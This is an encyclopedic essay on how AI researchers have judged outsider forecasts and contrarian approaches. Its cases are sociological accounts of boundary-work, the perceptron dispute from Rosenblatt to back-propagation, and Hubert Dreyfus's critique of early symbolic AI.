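# How the AI research community has judged outsider predictions and contrarian paradigms

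## Boundary-work, outsiders and fair judgement

Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have had to decide how seriously to take claims from people outside their field and from colleagues who reject its dominant approach. Some claims are about methods, such as whether neural networks (systems of simple connected units that learn the strength of their connections from data) could match programs built from explicit symbols and rules. Others are forecasts, such as that machines will reach human ability by a certain year, or that they will be dangerous when they do. These claims have come from philosophers, forecasters with no training in computer science, and AI researchers whose methods were no longer popular, among others. Some turned out to be right, some turned out to be wrong, and some are still disputed.

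Sociologists and philosophers have studied how older sciences judged outsiders and contrarians, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from their work. An outsider lacks the credentials, disciplinary background or institutional position of the people judging the claim. A contrarian rejects what most of the field believes, but may have every credential the field offers.

### How scientists draw the line

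Philosophers long looked for a test that would separate science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, meaning that a theory is scientific only if some possible evidence could refute it. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed instead to the norms of scientific life, such as organised scepticism. By the early 1980s many scholars thought the search had failed, because each proposed trait was either present in activities that nobody calls science or absent from much real scientific work. Yet schools still taught chemistry rather than alchemy, and public funders still supported physicists rather than psychics. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) asked how people draw this line in practice.

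His answer was that scientists do it themselves, in public, by crediting science with whichever characteristics best set it apart from the rival at hand, a practice he named boundary-work. He gave the example of John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and campaigned for public money and university places for science. The clergy stood in Tyndall's way because they had power over education and claimed credit for events that science might explain. When the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid, clergymen credited the nation's prayers. Engineers were also an obstacle, because many Britons believed that practical men had produced the steam engine and the telegraph without any help from research.

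Tyndall described science as empirical and useful when he argued against the clergy. He backed a proposal to test prayer by having the nation pray for one hospital and comparing its death rates before and after, though the experiment never took place. When he argued against the engineers, he described science as theoretical and valuable in itself, like Homer's *Iliad*. This second description also supported the case for government funding, because if science were only a source of profitable inventions, the government could leave industrialists to pay for it, as the prime minister William Gladstone often argued.

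Gieryn's next case is phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenologists held that the brain consists of separate organs, one for each mental faculty, and that a trained examiner could read their sizes from the bumps on a skull. Their leading advocate, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a man of science, which the city's anatomists and their allies set out to end. Combe believed that the cerebellum controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women. The philosopher William Hamilton tested the claim about size and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Hamilton challenged him to name one practising anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology. Combe answered that the experts had already declared their contempt for it and could not judge it fairly. He compared himself to Galileo and told his audiences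 to observe nature for themselves. Combe lost the dispute. Edinburgh University refused him its chair of logic, the School of Arts refused phrenologists its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section.

Gieryn's last case was only a year old when he wrote. Officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was building weapons from openly published American research, and in August 1982 the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at a conference of optical engineers. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences answered that university research was basic, that very little militarily useful technology leaked through it, and that the government should leave it unrestricted. It also reminded legislators that America's technological lead depended on that research. Gieryn granted that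 both statements could be true, but he was interested in how the panel drew a firm line between basic and applied science when it wanted freedom from control and blurred that line when it wanted money.

Gieryn drew three forms of boundary-work from these episodes. Scientists engage in expansion when they claim authority over ground that another profession holds, as Tyndall did. They engage in monopolisation, which later writers often call expulsion, when they cast rivals out with labels such as "pseudo" or "amateur", as the anatomists did. They protect their autonomy when they keep outside control away by blaming others for bad consequences, as they blamed exporters and spies in 1982. Gieryn added that scientists use the same rhetoric to separate disciplines, and even schools of thought within one discipline. Most quarrels in AI are of that internal kind. In *Cultural Boundaries of Science*,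 which has a chapter on cold fusion, Gieryn (1998) again found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from non-science.

### Four ways of being outside

A person can be outside a research community by credential (lacking the degree or certificate its members hold), by discipline (having trained in another subject), by institution (having no post or platform where the field does its work), or by paradigm (rejecting the approach its members share). People are often outsiders in only some of these ways.

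Thomas Kuhn, whose account of paradigms is discussed below, was an outsider to academic philosophy by training but an insider by position. He had a doctorate in physics and little formal training in philosophy, yet he held a post in Berkeley's philosophy department, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*. *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002), gives two more examples of people who were insiders in one respect and outsiders in another. Martin Fleischmann, who co-founded cold fusion research, was superbly qualified but left the accepted paradigm by continuing to believe in cold fusion after the mainstream had dismissed it. When the biologist Jacques Benveniste reported that water keeps a "memory" of substances diluted out of it, scientists brought in stage magicians to help judge the work. The magicians were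 central to the investigation despite having no scientific credentials.

The labels "insider" and "outsider" can be hard to apply in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. In June 2020 users found that a program for sharpening blurred photographs turned Black, Hispanic and Asian faces into white-looking ones. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the mostly white faces in the training data. Timnit Gebru, then co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, replied that biased data alone could not account for the harms of such systems, and asked LeCun to listen to people from marginalised groups. Tao and Varshney (2021), in *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society*, read the exchange as boundary-work between two insiders. LeCun belonged to the core of machine learning and probably had no experience of marginalisation; Gebru had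 that experience and standing in fairness research, but by their account was an outsider to the field at large. "Outsider" here means a member of a group that the field has historically under-represented, and has nothing to do with competence. Their reading does not settle whether skewed data explained the program's fault, which an experiment could decide regardless of who proposed the explanation.

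Machine-learning researchers seem to judge expertise first by credentials. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 publications on building machine-learning systems with the help of experts. Researchers in these studies often left "expert" undefined, and they seldom sought knowledge from people without formal education or professional certification in the subject. The review concerns whom researchers consult when they build a system, so it can only suggest how they decide whom to believe about the future of AI.

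### Paradigms, closure and expertise

A paradigm is the set of methods, problems and standards that a research community shares. Kuhn, who gave the word this meaning in 1962, also used it more narrowly for a model achievement, such as Newton's *Principia*, that later researchers imitate. In what he called normal science, researchers take the paradigm for granted and solve puzzles within it rather than try to refute it. They ignore or explain away results that do not fit if they can, and only a build-up of especially troublesome failures causes a crisis. Popper thought one reproducible contrary result should be enough to refute a theory. Kuhn held that no rule fixes how much a given failure should count, so competent people can disagree about when to abandon a paradigm.

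Kuhn thought progress required a strong shared commitment, because researchers who keep reopening the fundamentals never get far with the details. Some resistance to contrarians is therefore part of doing science properly. He also described immature sciences, which have no consensus, only rival schools with their own procedures and assumptions. That description may fit AI better for much of its history.

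Closure is the point at which a community treats a dispute as settled. Collins and Evans use the term "core-set" for the scientists whose own experiments or theories bear on the disputed question, perhaps a dozen people. These scientists know the most about the dispute but are slow to become certain because they hear every counter-argument. Scientists one step further out learn about it in simplified form, from journals and conversation, and make up their minds sooner. Funders speed up closure because they must decide whether to pay for a line of work, and their decisions make the remaining doubts harder to sustain. So when people say a field has rejected an idea, they may mean that a dozen specialists tried it and gave up, or that several thousand people heard they had.

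Collins and Evans also distinguish two levels of expertise above having none. Contributory expertise is enough to do research that advances a field. Interactional expertise is enough to discuss the field competently with specialists, but not to do the research. Their main example comes from the sociologist Brian Wynne, who studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from Chernobyl landed on their hills in 1986. The farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behaved on that ground, which mattered for limiting the contamination, and in some respects they knew more than the government's scientists. They had contributory expertise without formal qualifications, but they could not put what they knew in the scientists' terms, and the scientists made little effort to learn the farmers' terms. AIDS activists in San Francisco did better by learning the language of clinical research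 until the researchers let them into the discussion.

The distinction can also count against outsiders. In July 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask built to carry spent nuclear fuel, in front of television cameras, and invited the public to conclude from the intact flask that the method of transport was safe. Other experts pointed out that the board had removed the wheels from the flask's wagon and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Wheels or further rails could have made the crash worse, but viewers had no way of knowing that. Collins and Evans conclude that, outside their own specialism, scientists have no more technical authority than other citizens. If that is right, a researcher's fame in one branch of AI is poor evidence that they are right about another.

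### Claims about methods and claims about dates

The predictions "this method will fail" and "this will happen by 2030" are tested in different ways, but people often conflate them.

If a critic says that neural networks will never translate well and an enthusiast says that they eventually will, one good translation system proves the enthusiast right. No number of bad systems can prove the critic right, since the next might work. Both sides can still argue over what counts as the same method, because a system that finally works usually contains something new. And when a community decides that a method is hopeless and stops funding it, the success that would have refuted the critics may come decades late or never, which makes their prediction look better than it should.

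A timeline, meaning a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, can be checked on a particular date, but only if both sides have agreed beforehand on a definition of the event. Such definitions are hard to write. Many timelines are also probabilities. If a forecaster gives an event a 30 per cent chance of happening by 2030, that one outcome can't show whether the forecast was good. Only a record of many such forecasts can show whether the forecaster's probabilities are accurate. A person can easily be right about the method and badly wrong about the date, and a community that remembers only the missed date will reject the good idea along with the bad forecast.

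### Being right and getting a fair hearing

Any dispute of this kind raises the questions of whether the claim was right and whether the community responded reasonably given the evidence it had at the time. The answers can differ. Betting at even odds that a fair die will not land on six is sensible, even though the bet sometimes loses. Similarly, a field that rejects a claim with little evidence behind it may have judged well, even if the claim later proves true.

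In 1950 the psychiatrist Immanuel Velikovsky published *Worlds in Collision*, which argued that near-collisions between planets had caused catastrophes within recorded history. Astronomers were right to reject this, but some also put pressure on his publisher, Macmillan. The Linda Hall Library's *Immanuel Velikovsky* recounts that Harlow Shapley of Harvard and several others wrote to Macmillan before the book was out, suggesting that it withdraw, and that a few scientists threatened a boycott. Macmillan, which earned a great deal from textbooks, handed the book to another firm, according to Times Higher Education's *The Pseudoscience Wars*. The Harvard Crimson's *Some Should Not Be Heard* (1977) describes how Velikovsky's followers later claimed that a cabal of scientists was defending a vested interest in its own theories. They could point to the pressure on Macmillan as evidence, which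 a scathing review would not have given them.

Whether outsiders were right and whether their critics treated them fairly may each need to be split into smaller questions. Phrenologists were right that the brain is the organ of the mind, and physiological psychologists later took up some of their ideas, but they were wrong that the shape of the skull reveals mental faculties. Hamilton's measurements were a fair reply to a factual claim, whereas keeping phrenologists out of lecture halls needs a separate defence. In general, disbelief is easier to justify than penalties, which harm the outsider more and make it harder to find out when the critics are mistaken.

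Hindsight makes fair judgement harder, because once everyone knows who won, the winners look like experts and the losers like cranks or reactionaries. According to Collins and Evans, some of their fellow sociologists think one can tell who the experts were only after a dispute is settled. Collins and Evans reply that this doesn't help anyone who has to decide sooner, as every funder, reviewer and government adviser does.

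### The objection to boundary-work, and the reply

A sceptic can accept everything Gieryn wrote and still object that it does not show that any particular boundary is in the wrong place. The Edinburgh anatomists had a professional interest in excluding phrenologists, but phrenology was still mostly wrong. The language of boundary-work is also easy to abuse, because anyone whose work a field has rejected can call the rejection gatekeeping and mention Galileo, as Combe did. According to an essay in the London Review of Books, philosophers and sociologists agreed that Velikovsky's theory was absurd, but some looked for a standard that would prove it and others wondered whether any such standard existed.

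Gieryn largely conceded the point in advance. He denied that Tyndall or the anatomists had acted in bad faith, because he thought science really is both theoretical and empirical, and its spokesmen choose which side to show. He explained how scientists win authority but did not claim to say when they deserve it.

Collins and Evans go further. They treat expertise as real and acquired through long experience, which lets them say that a particular exclusion was a mistake. In their view, the scientists were wrong to exclude the Cumbrian farmers, who belonged among the experts, but the television audience of 1984 did not belong there. The historian Steven Shapin had found that Edinburgh politics influenced what the city's brain scientists believed they saw. Collins and Evans argue that this does not mean the scientists should have consulted local politicians about the brain, just as finding prejudice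 in the courts is no reason to add to it. They also argue that two sides can differ even when the boundary between them is blurred. In a later summary, they describe their theory as a weapon against excessive reliance on science and unrestrained suspicion of experts.

They admit that the reply has a gap. It works best inside a field whose standing nobody doubts, and they have "almost nothing to say" about which fields deserve that standing, beyond suggesting that a newcomer's knowledge should be continuous with what the core-set already knows. A shepherd's knowledge is continuous with a radiation ecologist's in this sense, but an astrologer's is not. They add that opinion about which fields are legitimate changes over time. In AI, the argument has often been about whether a whole approach or subject of research deserved a place. A contrarian paradigm is by definition discontinuous with the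 established one in some respect, so the continuity test would automatically count that against it. To judge such a case fairly, someone has to go through the arguments and experiments themselves.

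## The perceptron dispute, 1957–1988

Frank Rosenblatt had good credentials when he began the work that later made him a contrarian. He earned a doctorate in psychology at Cornell University in 1956 and joined the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, where the US Navy paid for his perceptron, a neural network that learned to sort images into classes. He was an outsider only by discipline, as a psychologist among engineers. Around 1960, neural networks were one of several respectable routes to machine intelligence. Ten years later most AI researchers considered them a dead end, and in the 1980s many changed their minds again. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) reconstructed the dispute from technical papers, letters and interviews with people on both sides, including Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT),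 the perceptron's most influential critics.

### The machine and its learning rule

Rosenblatt's first large machine, the Mark 1, had 400 light sensors arranged in a square "retina", 512 association units and eight response units. Each association unit received signals from up to 40 sensors through fixed, random wiring. Only the connections from association units to response units were adjustable, and small motors adjusted them by turning variable resistors. Researchers call this design a single-layer network because it has only one layer of adjustable connections.

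A response unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight, or strength, of its connection, adds up the results, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. For signals v₁, v₂, … (each 0 or 1), weights w₁, w₂, … and threshold θ, the output is 1 if w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise.

To train the machine, the operator shows it one image after another and compares each output with the correct answer. If they match, nothing changes. If a unit stayed silent when it should have fired, every connection that carried a signal gains a small fixed amount of weight. If the unit fired when it should have stayed silent, those connections lose the same amount. Writing t for the correct answer, o for the actual output and η for the size of the step, the rule is:

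change in wᵢ = η(t − o)vᵢ

For example, a unit might have two inputs with weights 0.2 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 and a step of 0.2, and be meant to fire when both inputs are on. The total is only 0.3, so the unit does not fire. The rule then raises the weights to 0.4 and 0.3, and the next time the total is 0.7 and the unit fires. The same procedure can adjust the threshold, which works like a negative weight on an input that is always on.

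In 1960 Rosenblatt published a proof that this procedure will find a setting of the adjustable weights that classifies every training image correctly, if such a setting exists. It will do so after a finite number of corrections, from any starting point, provided that every image keeps recurring. Minsky later said that he had not believed this at first and admired Rosenblatt for guessing it. But the convergence theorem does not show whether a correct setting exists for a given task, or how long the search will take.

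That same year, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff at Stanford University published a related rule that makes larger corrections for larger errors. After a visit from Rosenblatt, a group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built Minos, a machine with 6,600 adjustable weights.

### The claims of 1958

In July 1958 Rosenblatt and the Office of Naval Research presented the project to the press in Washington. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt told reporters that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that one more difficult step would let them translate speech as they heard it. He showed them a simulation on a Weather Bureau computer that identified whether a square was on the left or the right of a field and was correct 97 times out of 100.

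That was much less than recognising squares. Olazaran explains that the perceptron grouped images by how much they overlapped on its retina, so it could not tell that a square on the left and a square on the right had the same shape. Rosenblatt acknowledged this in his technical papers. His 1962 book listed fifteen open problems, including how to train connections before the last layer and how to separate a figure from its background. He also complained about the newspapers, comparing them to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". The newspapers were not wholly to blame, since Rosenblatt himself wrote in 1959 that the perceptron was the first machine capable of having original ideas.

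### What a single unit cannot do

The standard example of the perceptron's limits is "exclusive or", or XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single unit with inputs x₁ and x₂ would have to satisfy four conditions:

| x₁ | x₂ | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is greater than zero, w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights and threshold satisfies all four conditions, so training cannot produce one.

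One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the exclusive-or problem. This unit has a threshold of 1.5 and receives each input with a weight of 1, so it fires only when both are on. It connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The output unit also receives each input directly, with a weight of 1, and has a threshold of 0.5. With one input on, the output unit's total is 1 and it fires. With both on, its total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and it does not fire.

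Neural network researchers knew the limits of single-layer networks early. A 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins illustrated them with XOR and recommended adding layers. In *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, Liu (2024) describes as a myth the popular story that Minsky and Papert discovered the XOR problem in 1969 and the field collapsed. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function, and Minsky's own 1954 doctoral thesis was full of examples.

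### What Minsky and Papert proved and what they guessed

Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) studied networks that, like Rosenblatt's, had a layer of association units. These networks can compute XOR, because an association unit connected to both inputs can serve as the extra unit described above. So Minsky and Papert asked how many points of the retina an association unit must be connected to for the network to do a given task. They called the largest number of points that any one unit needs the order of the perceptron. They thought a perceptron was worth having only if its order stayed small, so that it classified the whole image by combining many simple local results.

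For some tasks the order cannot stay small. To compute parity, which extends XOR to many inputs, a perceptron must tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even. Minsky and Papert proved that this requires at least one association unit connected to every point on the retina. To compute connectedness, it must tell whether a figure is all in one piece. The order needed for this task grows without limit as the retina grows, and on a retina of 100 by 100 points some association units need connections to many hundreds of points.

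They also considered perceptrons in which each association unit receives signals only from within a small circle. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that a change at either end alone joins the pieces, but both changes together leave it in two pieces. No circle is wide enough to include both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the weighted total simply add. Let S be the weighted total for the original figure minus the threshold, and let a and b be the amounts that the left-hand and right-hand changes add to it. S must be negative, because the original figure is in two pieces. S + a and S + b must both be at least zero, because either change alone connects the figure. Since S is negative, b must be positive, and S + a + b must then be positive too. The network therefore wrongly classes the doubly changed figure as connected, which is the same contradiction as in the XOR case.

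These theorems are correct and apply to networks with one layer of adjustable connections, no feedback, and association units that each receive signals from only a small part of the image. Minsky and Papert proved nothing about networks with several adjustable layers and wrote very little about them. They saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to such networks, and offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem, and allowed that someone might yet find a powerful convergence theorem.

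### How the guess came to count as a proof

Researchers also disagreed about what the theorems showed. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that the single-layer machine was only a first step. He added that a model of human perception need not detect parity, because people cannot see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even. Minsky and Papert had pointed out that ordinary computer programs solve both parity and connectedness easily, which was a good argument against perceptrons as useful machines but a weaker one against them as models of the brain. Widrow told Olazaran that Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron so narrowly that their results hardly applied to the more complicated networks his group had been building.

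Yet most of the field took the book to show that neural networks as a whole were not worth pursuing. Olazaran argues that this conclusion did not follow from the mathematics, and that it prevailed because symbolic AI had by then acquired most of the money, computers and institutions. He cites an estimate that the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) supplied about 75 per cent of American funding for AI in the decade from 1964. Most of the agency's support went to a few centres, chiefly MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Rosenblatt never obtained funding on ARPA's scale. Marvin Denicoff, who managed research grants for the Navy, recalled that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000 when ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions.

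Supporters of symbolic AI also drew the boundaries of the field to exclude their rivals. In 1963 *Computers and Thought*, the main early anthology of AI research, left out neural networks on the ground that their progress was "barely discernible". In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own, though by then hardly anyone had the money to develop one.

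Meanwhile, the three main neural network groups had moved in different directions. Widrow's group turned to adaptive antennas and filters in the mid-1960s, and his learning rule was later used in modems and telephone echo cancellers. The group had named its artificial neuron Adaline, for "adaptive linear neuron", but changed the last word to "element" once neurons were out of fashion. The SRI group ran out of money for Minos and hired one of Minsky's students, Bertram Raphael, to teach them Lisp, the main programming language of symbolic AI. They then proposed a mobile robot, Shakey. Charles Rosen, the group's leader, said that selling the idea to ARPA took up to two years, partly because they had to convince people who disliked perceptrons. Only Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons, including a room-sized one called Tobermory, but his grants dwindled. He died in a sailing accident in 1971,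 on his forty-third birthday.

### Other explanations

Two of the three groups had already left by the time *Perceptrons* came out. This is evidence against the view that the book itself killed the field, which Minsky expressed in 1981 when he said that it had "put a stop" to papers on perceptrons. Michael Arbib, who worked on neural networks throughout the period, said in an interview quoted by Liu that he thought funding and fashion had shifted before the book appeared.

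The campaign against neural networks began long before the book. Minsky and Rosenblatt, who had attended the same high school in New York, were arguing at conferences in the late 1950s. In 1961 Minsky published a critique of perceptrons, and an SRI researcher warned Nils Nilsson, who was considering a job there, that neural network research was "premature" and could damage his reputation. Papert later admitted that he and Minsky had written partly out of hostility, because they thought neural networks were wasting money and effort. This fits Olazaran's account, since he dates the effect of Minsky and Papert's arguments to the mid-1960s.

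A more serious rival explanation is that nobody knew how to train more than one layer. The learning rule compares a unit's output with the correct answer, but units in the middle of a network have no given correct answer. Widrow's group tried for years to adapt two layers at once, and he said that this failure, if anything, was why he stopped. Nilsson and Rosen remembered the same obstacle at SRI. These researchers wanted neural networks to work and had every reason to keep looking. Olazaran reports their testimony in full, but his method largely excludes the training problem as a cause, because he holds that a position's technical superiority results from a dispute and so cannot explain how the dispute ended. His own interviews suggest that the training problem was a cause. It explains much of why people left in the mid-1960s, but not why the field then treated an admitted guess as a theorem.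 Olazaran's account of money and institutions is a more convincing explanation of that.

Costly hardware mattered less. The Mark 1's motor-driven weights filled a room, and Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt's work while at the Navy, thought a larger machine would have been pointless with the components of the time. But the experiments that revived the field in 1986 were small. Papert said researchers could easily have run them in 1970, while Minsky thought the computers of that time were perhaps too slow and expensive. Liu doubts that researchers could have achieved much in the 1970s even if they had had a way to train networks with several layers.

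Inflated promises probably made Rosenblatt's colleagues angrier with him, but they are the weakest explanation for why only his side lost its funding, because symbolic AI researchers made them too. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it. The article was about the robot Shakey, and Rosen remembered it as useful publicity. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was already attacking symbolic AI for its forecasts, but ARPA kept funding it.

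Most of the first-hand testimony dates from around 1989, more than twenty years after the events. By then neural networks were popular again and the participants all had reputations to protect, so what they recalled about motives deserves less weight than the dates and the grants.

### Back-propagation and the second edition

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published back-propagation, a successful method for training networks with several layers. It depends on a small change to Rosenblatt's units. The output of his units jumped from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so a slight change in a weight usually had no effect and didn't show which way to adjust it. The new units had a smooth S-shaped response, so every small change in a weight changed the output a little, by an amount that could be computed with calculus.

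Training begins with a forward pass, in which the network produces an output and the program calculates the error δ of each output unit. The program then works backwards. It gives each middle unit j a share of the blame that depends on how strongly the unit is connected to the units that went wrong:

δⱼ = (slope of unit j's response) × (sum over output units k of wₖⱼδₖ)

Here wₖⱼ is the weight of the connection from unit j to output unit k. Once the program has computed an error for every unit, it adjusts each weight in proportion to both the signal the connection carried and the error of the unit that received it. Then the cycle starts again.

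This procedure has no equivalent of Rosenblatt's guarantee. Because it always moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error, it can get stuck where every small change increases the error, even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Rumelhart and his colleagues reported that this seldom mattered in practice. According to Liu, Hinton had at first rejected the idea partly for this reason, and accepted it only after a method he preferred had disappointed him.

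Rosenblatt had already used the term "back-propagating" in 1962 for a procedure that passed errors backwards, though he had no mathematical theory of how well it worked. Around 1971 Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, took a workable version to Minsky, who was not interested. Werbos's thesis committee told him that training a multilayer perceptron was not enough for a doctorate, so he applied the mathematics to political forecasting instead. Werbos's story comes mostly from his own account, but Minsky told Olazaran in an interview that he remembered Werbos and had not considered the idea practical.

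Minsky and Papert answered the revival in an expanded edition of *Perceptrons* in 1988. Rumelhart's group had needed 45,200 presentations to train a network to compute parity for four inputs, and Minsky and Papert asked whether that result was good or bad. They argued that methods of this kind break down on larger problems, and that extra layers would not help with connectedness. This time the criticism deterred few researchers. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg had already used back-propagation to train a network to pronounce English text.

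Both sides were also revising the history. Papert now wrote that more than half of the 1969 book had reported findings in the perceptron's favour, and that AI researchers had "appropriated" it as proof that neural networks were universally bad. Some introductions to neural networks still blamed Rosenblatt for overselling and left out the limitations he had published himself.

### Who was right, and who was fair

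Rosenblatt was right that networks of simple units could learn difficult classifications and that adding layers was the way forward. The success of deep learning from 2012 confirmed this on a far larger scale. His timeline was badly wrong, since instant speech translation was still decades away. Minsky and Papert were right about single-layer networks but wrong to think that extending them to several layers would be sterile.

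Most individual researchers responded reasonably. Widrow and the SRI group left after years of failing to solve a problem they understood well, and ARPA had grounds for preferring symbolic programs, which were then solving harder problems. This justified giving neural networks only a small share of the money, but they got almost none. Minsky and Papert had themselves called the multilayer question an important research problem, and a few grants of the Navy's size would have kept some people working on it while taking little money from symbolic AI. Werbos had a workable answer within about two years of the publication of *Perceptrons*, and needed only an adviser willing to let him pursue it.

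## Hubert Dreyfus and the critics of early AI

While neural networks were losing their funding, Hubert Dreyfus was criticising the symbolic AI that displaced them. He taught philosophy at MIT, where Minsky and Papert ran their laboratory, so he was an outsider to AI by discipline but worked at one of the field's main centres. He drew on Martin Heidegger and the later Ludwig Wittgenstein, who both denied that anyone could reduce everyday human skill to a theory made of facts and rules. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared the field's progress with its promises and concluded that the field was probably close to its limits. The paper grew out of a talk at the RAND Corporation, the Californian research institute where Newell and Simon had done much of their early work.

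### Simon's predictions

Dreyfus began with a talk that Herbert Simon had given in November 1957. Simon predicted that within ten years:

- a digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
- a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
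- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about what such programs are like.

Simon added that machines that could think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle every kind of problem the human mind had tackled. The deadline was two years away when Dreyfus wrote.

### Four stalled areas

Dreyfus reviewed four areas of research and found that most had quick success on easy tasks, followed by confident forecasts and then very little further progress.

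A program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner at a reduced form of chess in 1956. Four years later, a program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Among the games, only draughts (checkers) had gone well, where Arthur Samuel's program beat a former Connecticut champion.

In problem solving, Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems taken from *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work of logic. Its successor, the General Problem Solver, could solve puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river. But in 1962 Newell reviewed the difficulties of organising such programs and admitted that most remained at least partly unsolved. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, had predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within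 three years, but this did not happen.

Five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years. Programs could look up words but could not use context to choose between their meanings. Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary, now called the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation "grim". In pattern recognition, programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and identify hand-printed letters, but nearly all relied on features a programmer had chosen.

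Much of this evidence came from AI researchers' own publications, so readers could check it without trusting a philosopher's judgement of computers.

### Three abilities that programs lacked

Dreyfus thought the four areas had stalled for the same reason. He argued that people can process information in three ways that the programs could not, and so avoid the difficulties that stopped the programs.

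He called the first "fringe consciousness", meaning awareness of things outside the focus of attention. A chess player whom Newell and Simon had recorded thinking aloud said he noticed an undefended rook, and only then worked through possible moves. Simon supposed the player had found the rook by a rapid unconscious search. Dreyfus asked why, if that search was so good, the player did not continue it until the best move came to mind, instead of switching to a slow, clumsy conscious one. He concluded that players first "zero in" on a promising part of the board, guided by a vague sense of the whole position, and "count out" moves afterwards. Chess programs could only count out, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of moves they look ahead.

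People can also tell what is essential to a problem from what is not. Newell, Shaw and Simon sorted a program's twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones to help it plan proofs in logic. Dreyfus pointed out that they did this sorting themselves, before the program ran, and he thought it was the part of the work that needed insight.

The remaining ability was tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" means one distance to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, and neither listener needs an exact figure. Dreyfus took his main example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a specialist in machine translation. In a story about a boy looking for his toy box, readers know at once that the pen in "The box was in the pen" is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought that a program would need a universal encyclopedia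 to know this, and that nobody could supply one. Dreyfus added that the encyclopedia would not be enough, because the meaning of each word depends on its context, and the context consists of other words whose meanings are equally unsettled. A computer that had to fix every meaning exactly would therefore reason in a circle.

Dreyfus conceded that because the brain obeys the laws of physics, a digital computer could in principle simulate it by solving the equations that describe it. He dismissed this as useless in practice because nobody knew the equations and even the simplest reaction would take far too long to compute.

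Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities into four classes:

| Class | Examples | Can a digital computer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic: meaning and context are irrelevant | Memorising nonsense syllables; word-by-word translation | Yes |
| Simple formal: exact rules, and few enough possibilities to calculate | Noughts and crosses; draughts; proofs in elementary logic | Yes |
| Complex formal: exact rules, but too many possibilities to calculate | Chess; Go; harder mathematics | Only to a small extent |
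| Non-formal: depends on meaning and on a context that nobody has spelled out | Ordinary language; riddles; recognising varied or distorted patterns | No |

Dreyfus concluded that significant progress on the complex formal and non-formal classes would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", whose only existing prototype was the human brain. In the meantime, he recommended systems in which people supplied the insight and computers did the calculation. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had produced quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

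### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert (1968) answered in an MIT memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, which also addressed two articles Dreyfus had published in 1967. Papert said he objected to people praising bad arguments because they liked the conclusions, and did not mind what Dreyfus concluded about machines.

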